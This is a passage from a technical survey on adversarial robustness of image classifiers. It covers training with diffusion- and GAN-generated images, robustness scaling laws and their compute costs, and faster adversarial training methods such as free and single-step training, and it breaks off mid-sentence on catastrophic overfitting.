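Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, compared five generators:

- a Gaussian distribution fitted to the images of each class, which gives very blurry pictures
- VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into images
- BigGAN and StyleGAN2, two generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose training rewards images that a second network cannot tell from real ones
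- DDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activations near its last layer. They then summarise each set of activations by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

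$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images. A lower score means a closer match. With a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the FID is $0.25+0.04=0.29$.

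The table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and a million images from each generator.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

A lower FID generally meant higher robust accuracy, but DDPM beat StyleGAN2 by 2.6 points despite a slightly worse FID. FID is known not to penalize copying, so a generator that reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly but add nothing new.

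Gowal and colleagues suggested that StyleGAN2 had memorised some training images. Of 10,000 StyleGAN2 images, 28.1% were closest to a training image and 27.2% to a test image, while for DDPM the two shares were almost equal. But a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance in a sample this size, so memorisation remains an unproven explanation.

Variety has a clearer effect. A network trained only on generated images reached 58.4% robust accuracy with DDPM images and 43.3% with BigGAN images. The BigGAN-trained network's robust accuracy was about 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10 test images, while the gap for DDPM was about 6 points. BigGAN images are therefore easy to classify robustly, but a network learns little from them about real photographs. Training on a million DDPM images alone also gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real images alone.

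### How robustness transfers to real images

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proved a bound on how much robustness a classifier can lose when it moves from generated to real images. The paper measured robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input the classifier gets wrong.

A classifier's robustness on an image can be measured as the distance to the nearest image it misclassifies. Moving the image changes this distance by at most the length of the move. So if every generated image is paired with a real one from the same class, average robustness on the two sets can differ by at most the average distance within the pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound, called the conditional Wasserstein distance. Drawing more images from the generator makes the classifier's performance on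 generated images more reliable, but only a better generator can reduce this distance.

The distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues trained *discriminators*, networks that tell real images from generated ones. Even a small discriminator was right almost 100% of the time for every generator, so its accuracy could not be used to rank them. They therefore let an attacker perturb the images. If the real and generated images are close together, small perturbations are enough to confuse the discriminator. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the discriminator's accuracy, plotted against perturbation size, and the 50% line. ARC correctly predicted which generators would help most, while FID did not.

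Sehwag and colleagues also found diffusion models more useful than GANs. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised robust accuracy by up to 7.5 points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and certified accuracy by up to 7.6 points under $\ell_2$. The certified gain shows that generated images do more than make attacks less effective.

### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept almost the same training method. EDM reaches an FID of about 1.8 on CIFAR-10 when it generates images by class, compared with about 3.2 for DDPM. The next table combines their results with those of Gowal and colleagues.

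| Network | Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
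| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

On the smaller network, one million EDM images were as useful as 100 million DDPM images, with a fifth of the training. They also matched 500,000 web images, with which the same architecture had reached 63.05%. On CIFAR-100, the best EDM result was 42.67%, compared with 36.88% for the best network trained on web images.

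Wang and colleagues tested the effect of image quality directly by varying the number of denoising steps. Each result below comes from a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images.

| Denoising steps | FID, by class | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
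| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Going from 5 to 10 steps improved robust accuracy by about five points, but further improvements in FID added only about half a point. Class-conditional images gave better results than unconditional images despite having a worse FID (2.48 versus 1.96). This may be because their labels were more accurate, since the class-conditional generator did not need a classifier to assign them.

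### The number of images and the length of training

Researchers can also vary the amount of generated data over a much wider range than Carmon and colleagues could with web images. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on sets of different sizes.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
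| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images, and accuracy rose slowly after that. Wang and colleagues thought the network was too small to use all the data. The schedule also limits what the largest sets can add, because 400 epochs of training use only about 14 to 16 million generated images, counting repeats, and so leave out most of the 50 million.

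Models gain more from the larger generated sets when they train longer. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

### Why the images help without new information

A generator trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier contains only information from those images and whatever its designers built into it. A tiny amount of outside information may enter when researchers choose the generator version with the best FID, because the Inception network used to compute FID was trained on ImageNet. This seems far too little to explain gains of six to nine points.

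One explanation is that the generator's built-in assumptions suit images better than the classifier's. The Gaussian model from earlier sections shows how this could work. With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=10$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and one labeled example, averaging gave a robust error of about 84%. Suppose a generator estimates the class mean from that example and produces new points around its estimate. Averaging a million of these points gives the same estimate, so the robust error stays at about 84%.

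Now suppose the entries of $\theta^*$ come in blocks of 100 equal values, much as neighbouring pixels often have similar colours. A generator designed for such blocks averages the noise within each one, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 1. A classifier trained on this generator's points does not itself assume the blocks, but it is about as good as one trained on 100 real examples, and its robust error is close to zero.

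The comparison of generators supports this explanation. All five learned from the same 50,000 images, but their benefits ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 points, so the difference must come from how the generators work and how researchers trained them.

Another explanation is that generated images fill the gaps between training images. An ordinary classifier already labels most images in these gaps correctly, but adversarial training can make the new network stable only around the images it sees. Gowal and colleagues proved that a classifier with unlimited capacity can become as robust as one trained on the real distribution under three conditions:

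- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images near every realistic image.

The first two conditions ensure that labels do not conflict within a norm ball, so the new classifier can reach zero robust error on generated images. The third extends this result to all real images. Most generated images can be unrealistic under these conditions, but a classifier with limited capacity needs the generated distribution to match the real one.

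To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN images as the real data. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, and increased the number of classes in the BigGAN part from zero to ten. Larger networks gained more from the added classes. With all ten, a WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18.

The labels do not need to be perfect in practice. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images reached a robust accuracy of 58.2% when the classifier that labeled them was only 74% accurate, compared with 60.7% when the classifier was 96% accurate. The evidence from blurry images is weaker. Their 0.93-point gain is the best result from several mixing ratios, and the baseline varied by 0.39 points between runs. However, every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement.

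Generated images also make memorisation harder, because a network cannot fit millions of images as easily as 50,000. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a million generated images raised robust accuracy at the last epoch by 18 points. Early stopping without generated images recovers about nine of those points, so preventing late overfitting accounts for roughly half of the gain. Whether generated images prevent overfitting also depends on the model that produced them. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a million DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, but a million from BigGAN or VDVAE did not.

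These explanations can all be true at once. A generator with suitable assumptions produces varied and realistic images, and those images cover the gaps and prevent memorisation. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

### Learning from the diffusion model's representations

If a diffusion model contains useful assumptions about images, a classifier might learn from them without using any generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, tested this with a method called diffusion representation alignment. For each training image, they:

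1. add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the activations in the middle of that model;
2. pass the attacked version of the image through the classifier and record its activations before the final layer;
3. use a small extra network to convert the classifier's activations into the same format, and add a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the two.

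The diffusion model and the extra network are needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the same EDM that produced the generated images.

| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
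| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. Clean accuracy also improved in every case, by 4.6 points without generated images and by about one point with them.

The first row is good evidence for the explanation based on assumptions, since the classifier gained from the diffusion model without seeing any new images. A control experiment also supports it. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder half of the diffusion model to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, then aligned a classifier with that encoder. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, from 63.35% without alignment. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images.

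The gain was smaller with generated images than without them, so the two uses of the diffusion model probably overlap. But their effects on the classifier differ. Huang and colleagues counted the principal components of its activations needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, while alignment alone increased it to 42.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, and point to earlier work showing that these images are easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues' results only partly support that doubt, because quality made a large difference until the FID fell below about 2.5, and little difference after that.

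### Certified accuracy in larger networks

Generated images also help 1-Lipschitz networks, whose robustness can be proved. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certified $\ell_2$ radius is the gap between the top two class scores divided by $\sqrt2$. A gap of 0.2, for example, certifies a radius of about 36/255.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network that can grow to billions of parameters. As they enlarged it on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. They attributed the fall to robust overfitting on a small dataset and added images from a diffusion model.

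| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Doubling the network's size improved every figure when training included generated images. Without them, the larger network was better at the smallest radius but worse at the other two. At 256 million parameters, generated images added 6 to 12 points, with the largest gain at the largest radius. This is strong evidence that a lack of data had limited the larger network.

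On ImageNet, which has many more real images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 40.3% to 41.2% as the network grew from one to two billion parameters, without any generated images.

### Larger datasets and the generator's own training data

At first, generated images helped adversarial training much less on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images to the training set of a ResNet-152, with perturbations bounded by 4/255. The added images raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points after 100 epochs of training but by only 0.9 points, from 44.4% to 45.3%, after 200. A smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.2 points.

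Huang and colleagues' baselines improved more with four million images from a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and from 51.6% to 54.9% on a vision transformer. The better generator may explain the larger gains, but these networks had also learned from other images before adversarial training began.

A shortage of training images can also limit the generator. TinyImageNet contains small versions of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 21.6% on it. Wang and colleagues trained EDM on TinyImageNet alone, and a million of its images raised this to 23.4%. When they generated images of the same 200 classes with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, which has many more photographs, robust accuracy reached 31.3%, a gain about five times as large.

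## Scaling laws for model size, data and computation

Researchers can generate as many training images as they want, but they still have to work out how large a network to train on them, how long to train it, and how much robustness the extra computation brings. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as the number of parameters and training images.

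### Power laws and how researchers fit them

In the simplest scaling law, the loss $L$ is a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log L = \log A - \alpha\log N$$

The second form describes a straight line. Researchers train networks of several sizes, plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the size, and read $\alpha$ from the slope. If $\alpha$ is 0.24, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the loss by 1.74, whatever the starting size.

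A loss cannot fall to zero if some images are impossible to classify, so many scaling laws add a constant floor $E$. The law then plots as a curve instead of a straight line on log-log axes, and researchers fit its constants numerically. They infer $E$ from how the curve bends over the sizes they could train, rather than observing it directly.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes power laws as a remarkably consistent finding across neural networks, but warns that their exponents are not universal and that the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

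### Computation with a fixed set of images

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how long added computing power could keep improving robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained 320 networks, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. The networks ranged in size from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. Training used one to ten attack steps, plain or TRADES loss, and either no generated images or one million.

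They measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Their runs covered about two orders of magnitude. They divided this range into 19 bins, took the best accuracy under AutoAttack in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit explained 76% of the variation. The exponent is so small that doubling the computation raises an accuracy of 60% by about 0.4 points, and a tenfold increase adds 1.4 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra computation improves accuracy much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where researchers have observed far faster growth.

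The formula is not a general limit. It implies that going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computation, but Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% with the largest of these architectures, using better images and five times as many epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues used the same million images in every run that had generated data, so larger networks and longer training soon had little new to learn from. Their own results also suggest that the data limited accuracy, which grew faster with computation when training included generated images. With those images, network size mattered more and the choice of loss mattered less.

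They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. A WRN-70-16 trained with one million generated images has a published robust accuracy of 63.58%. Their version, built from the published descriptions and code, reached only 59.92%, and their best network reached 60.14%. They checked the code and settings without finding the cause. By their formula, closing a gap of 3.7 points would take roughly 400 times as much computation, a larger increase than their experiments covered. Small details of training can therefore hide the effect of scale, especially since they could run each setting only once.

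### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the amount and quality of the images. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. The images had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65 (lower is better). Five levels came from the diffusion model EDM with different numbers of denoising steps, and the other two came from newer generators, PFGM++ and DG. For DG, PFGM++, and EDM with 7 or 20 denoising steps, the training sets contained 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million images. For the other three quality levels, the largest set had 30 million.

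Each network saw nearly every image only once, so a larger training set meant new images. Otherwise, training followed Wang and colleagues' recipe. The loss in the scaling law is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images after a 40-step PGD attack.

Their main formula has one term for the network's size, one for the number of images $D$ and one for the floor. Written in terms of FID, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

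Here $\epsilon$ is a fitted exponent, not the bound on the attack. The fit gave

- $A=6.69$ and $\alpha=0.24$ for the network's size
- $B=9.89$, $\beta=0.23$ and $\zeta=-0.28$ for the number of images
- $E=0.48$ and $\epsilon=0.16$ for the floor

A higher FID raises the floor, because $\epsilon$ is positive. It also shrinks the middle term, because $\zeta$ is negative, so adding poor-quality images lowers the loss less than adding good ones.

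Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants to the DG runs and the two quality exponents to three sets of EDM images. The formula then predicted the losses on two held-out sets, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76. It fitted poorly on the worst images, with an FID of 35.54. They therefore also fitted a more complicated formula, in which low quality limits how much a network can gain from more data, and this formula described all seven sets.

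### The cost of adversarial training

The computation for a training run is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} = 7822\,N D$$

This was accurate to within 1% for every run. For example, their largest network, a WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. The product of the two is $1.83\times10^{17}$, and multiplying by 7,822 gives about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The usual formula for the training compute of language models is $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For adversarial training, the constant is about 1,300 times larger.

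The smaller reason is the attack. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. A step of adversarial training costs about 27:

- The ten attack steps cost 20, because each needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes the gradient only for the image.
- One more forward pass gives the network's output on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison.
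- The TRADES loss needs two forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image.
- The final backward pass covers both images and also computes gradients for the parameters, which costs 4.

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training. The ratio is lower than eleven, the number of gradient computations, because the attack doesn't compute gradients for the parameters.

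The larger reason is that convolutional layers reuse their weights. Dividing 7,822 by 27 gives about 290 FLOPs per parameter in each forward pass. A language model typically uses each parameter once per token, which takes 2 FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition). At 2 FLOPs per use, a WideResNet uses each weight about 145 times per image.

That number follows from the architecture. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in the image. A WideResNet has three groups of layers, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, and each group has about four times as many weights as the one before. The average number of uses per weight is

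$$\frac{1\times1024 + 4\times256 + 16\times64}{1+4+16} = \frac{3072}{21}\approx146$$

Most of the gap with language models comes from counting a whole image as one training example, which contributes a factor of about 145. The remaining factor of 9 is due to robustness.

### Earlier networks were too large for their data

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network has to train on fewer images. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it as much as 1% more images, since either change increases computation by 1%. In the formula, this happens when $\alpha$ times the size term equals $\beta$ times the data term.

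The next table applies the formula to three networks at an FID of 1.65, where the floor is 0.561. The first is Wang and colleagues' best network. The second, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, could train on about 338 million samples with the same computation. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their runs, $\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

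| Network | Training samples | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.695 | 73.7% | 73.71% |

For the WRN-70-16, 1% more images would have lowered the loss about 1.6 times as much as 1% more parameters, so the network was too large for the amount of data it trained on. The two effects are nearly equal for the WRN-82-8, which is less than a third the size and was more robust with the same training compute. This agrees with Prach and Lampert's view that data limits robustness on CIFAR-10 more than network size does.

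The predictions match the measurements slightly less closely than they appear to. They are for the 40-step PGD attack, under which accuracy is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so all three networks did about a point better than the formula implies. One likely reason is that all three also trained on real CIFAR-10 images, while the runs behind the formula used only generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues added one real image for every seven generated ones in their record networks.

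The WRN-94-16 still holds the CIFAR-10 record. Its 500 million training samples came from 300 million different generated images, some of which were used twice. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, more than Wang and colleagues' network, which had trained on both kinds. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched Wang and colleagues' robustness with 20% less training computation.

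The formula implies that the best network size grows as $\text{FLOPs}^{0.48}$ and the best number of images as $\text{FLOPs}^{0.52}$. With ten times the computation, the best network is about 3.0 times larger and is trained on about 3.3 times as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar balance for language models in 2022.

The best balance between network size and number of images depends on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated this balance without the formula, by taking the lowest loss that any network had reached at each level of computation. With the lowest-quality images, the best network size grew as $\text{FLOPs}^{0.73}$ and the number of images only as $\text{FLOPs}^{0.27}$, because adding more of these images helped little. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43.

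A network does not have to be exactly the best size. A network half that size needs only about 10% more training computation if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images, and it then takes less computation to run.

### The predicted plateau

With unlimited parameters and images, only the floor remains. At an FID of zero, where generated images match real ones perfectly by this measure, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. The predicted plateau near 90% comes from this figure. With the best current images, at an FID of 1.65, accuracy would level off at about 84%.

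Progress towards the plateau is slow. Each tenfold increase in computation, split well between size and data, removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. A tenfold increase over the record network's computation would add about 2.4 points, and a second would add about 1.8. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, around 7,000 times the record's computation, the formula predicts about 80% on PFGM++ images.

Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance near 90%, based on a small study, and estimated that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. Running at full speed, 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time would need around 3,000 years to do this much computation. According to their formula, the best network for that amount of computation would have about 3 trillion parameters and be trained on 45 trillion images.

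That estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy. The curve is so flat near its ceiling that raising the target from 88% to 89% multiplies the necessary computation by about 1,200. The floor, $E$, is also known only roughly. Refitting the formula with some runs that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out raises $E$ from 0.48 to 0.49, which lowers the ceiling by about 0.7 points. The estimate of $10^{30}$ supports the conclusion that scaling this recipe to human level is impractical, but it is too uncertain to treat as a precise figure.

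### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The runs used to fit the formula ranged from about $2\times10^{17}$ to $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, or three orders of magnitude. The estimate for human performance extrapolates almost ten orders of magnitude further. The record network used about six times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and its result is good evidence for the formula at that scale.

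The plateau depends on the form of the equation. Bartoldson and colleagues' three methods gave different losses for $10^{25}$ FLOPs on the same PFGM++ images:

| Method | Predicted loss | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power law through the lowest losses, no floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% |
| Formula with a quality limit on data | 0.63 | 79% |

They described the methods as leading to similar conclusions, and all three do imply that Wang and colleagues' network was too large. But the first method's loss of 0.50 is below the main formula's floor of 0.56, the lowest loss it allows on these images. Curves with and without a floor both fit the runs, so the runs cannot establish that a floor exists.

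Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. A straight line fits the observed runs very well, but the lowest loss among the DG runs is about 0.73 according to the formula, far above 0.48. The relationship cannot stay linear down to zero loss, because the line gives an accuracy of 126% there.

Bartoldson and colleagues also excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. This removed 12 of the 40 DG runs. The WRN-82-8 is in the excluded range but did better than predicted, so the exclusion probably matters little for networks near the 100-million limit.

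*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that a scaling law extrapolates reliably only if its runs cover a range of ratios of data to parameters. The remaining runs cover a wide range, from about 0.016 to 1.7 images per parameter, but the ideal network at $10^{30}$ FLOPs would have about 16, well above that range.

These results cover only one dataset and one family of networks. Nobody yet knows whether other datasets have the same exponents or a similar plateau. On CIFAR-100, where the record on RobustBench is 42.67%, the ceiling could be quite different. Vision transformers may also scale differently from WideResNets.

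The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. The alignment method of Huang and colleagues, for example, added 0.5 to 0.7 points even with 20 or 50 million generated images. Near the current record, the formula predicts that a gain of this size would otherwise take about one and a half to two times the computation. Such changes in method could shift the whole curve, and perhaps the floor too.

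### Records and laws since 2024

In April 2026, the WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and the newest entries dated from 2024. The lack of newer entries is consistent with a scaling law that predicts slow progress, but it is weak evidence for a plateau. One of the processors in Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, running at full speed, would take roughly a year to perform ten times the record's computation. With 25,000 of them, $10^{25}$ FLOPs would take about 11 days. A run of that size would be expensive but possible for a large company, and it would show whether accuracy is closer to 80% or 88%.

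In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it repeatedly with a filter that preserves edges, during both training and use. They report 0.6 points more robust accuracy than the previous record with about 35% of the training computation, although in their abstract they rank the network second under AutoAttack. Across three orders of magnitude, they needed two to eight times less computation to match other networks.

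Random noise can also hinder an attack without making the network more robust. A WRN-28-4 with the noise and filters scored 67.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.28% without them. Under AutoAttack's version for random defences, it scored 62.36%, so more than half of the gain disappeared. RobustBench excludes random defences because, as Huang and colleagues point out, adaptive attacks frequently break them. If the saving in computation is real, reaching human performance would take about $10^{29}$ FLOPs instead of $10^{30}$, which is still impractical.

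Newer scaling laws cover other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on a range of vision models fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks included random perturbations, masks with geometric shapes, and unusual versions of ImageNet images. None of these searches a norm ball for the worst perturbation, so the result does not conflict with the slower gains on CIFAR-10. Extrapolated to about 35 billion parameters, the fitted line would reach a success rate of zero, which is implausible.

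*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models need to bring an attack's success rate down to 10%. The computation required grew with model size, with an exponent that stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one size was left out of the fit. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation. A fit to the smaller models correctly predicted how much the largest one needed. But when training used a weaker attack that changes words at random, no model reached the target. More computation could not make up for the weaker attack, which limits how much computation researchers can save by simplifying it.

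## Cheaper attacks and training on larger datasets

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into attacking every image in every epoch. Researchers have reduced it by reusing gradients, taking a single attack step, or attacking only some of the images. These reductions matter most on ImageNet, where the usual 224-by-224 input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

### Reusing gradients

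Ordinary training runs a backward pass to compute the gradient for the network's parameters. The same pass can also give the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a method on this:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the network with the parameter gradient.
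3. Move every value of the perturbation by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the image gradient's sign, and cut it back to the permitted range.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all, then use the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Every pass therefore trains the network and improves the attack at the same time. To keep the number of updates constant, training runs for $1/m$ as many epochs. With $m=4$, for example, it runs for 23 epochs instead of 92.

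The table shows results for a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On ImageNet, free training took less than 50 hours on four graphics processors, whereas an earlier project had used 128 processors. With a bound of 2/255, a ResNet-50 reached 43.4% robust accuracy. At 4/255, it reached 31.8%, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which took 3.5 times as long. Using a larger network nearly made up for free training's weaker attack. A ResNet-152 reached 36.0% with free training, in about 70% of the time that PGD training of the ResNet-50 took.

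Repeating each batch too many times lowers accuracy because the network trains on less varied data. On ImageNet, raising the number of repeats $m$ from 4 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 64.4% to 58.1% and robust accuracy from 43.4% to 40.0%.

### A single step from a random starting point

Mądry and colleagues had found that training with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), an attack that takes one full-size step, gave no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got robustness to PGD from one-step training by starting the step from a random point in the norm ball. With $\epsilon$ at 8 levels, they use a step size of 10. If the gradient is positive, a colour value that starts 5 levels above its original moves to 15 above, and the method cuts it back to 8. A value that starts 5 below ends 5 above, inside the ball. Each update takes two gradient computations,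 one for the attack and one for the parameters.

They also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run, and 16-bit arithmetic. The next table gives the time needed to reach about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original settings | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free, original settings | 205 | 674 |
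| Seven-step PGD, fast settings | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast settings | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, fast settings | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the saving came from the short schedule, faster arithmetic and a smaller network (ResNet-18). The less computationally intensive attack contributed less than a factor of three.

Single-step training also produced less robust models than seven-step PGD. In longer runs with the fast settings, it reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The 45.8% that free training had matched was therefore a low target.

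On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for free training. Single-step training had nearly the same robust accuracy at 2/255 and about one point less at 4/255, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower.

Because a single-step attack is weak, networks trained against it might only have appeared robust. Wong and colleagues tested this on small MNIST networks, for which a solver can compute exact robust accuracy. At a bound of 0.1, that accuracy was 96.8% with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

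### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can collapse without warning. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues had named this *catastrophic overfitting*. It differs from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects training with strong attacks.

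The cause is a loss of local linearity. A single step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the norm ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with the *gradient alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between two gradients:

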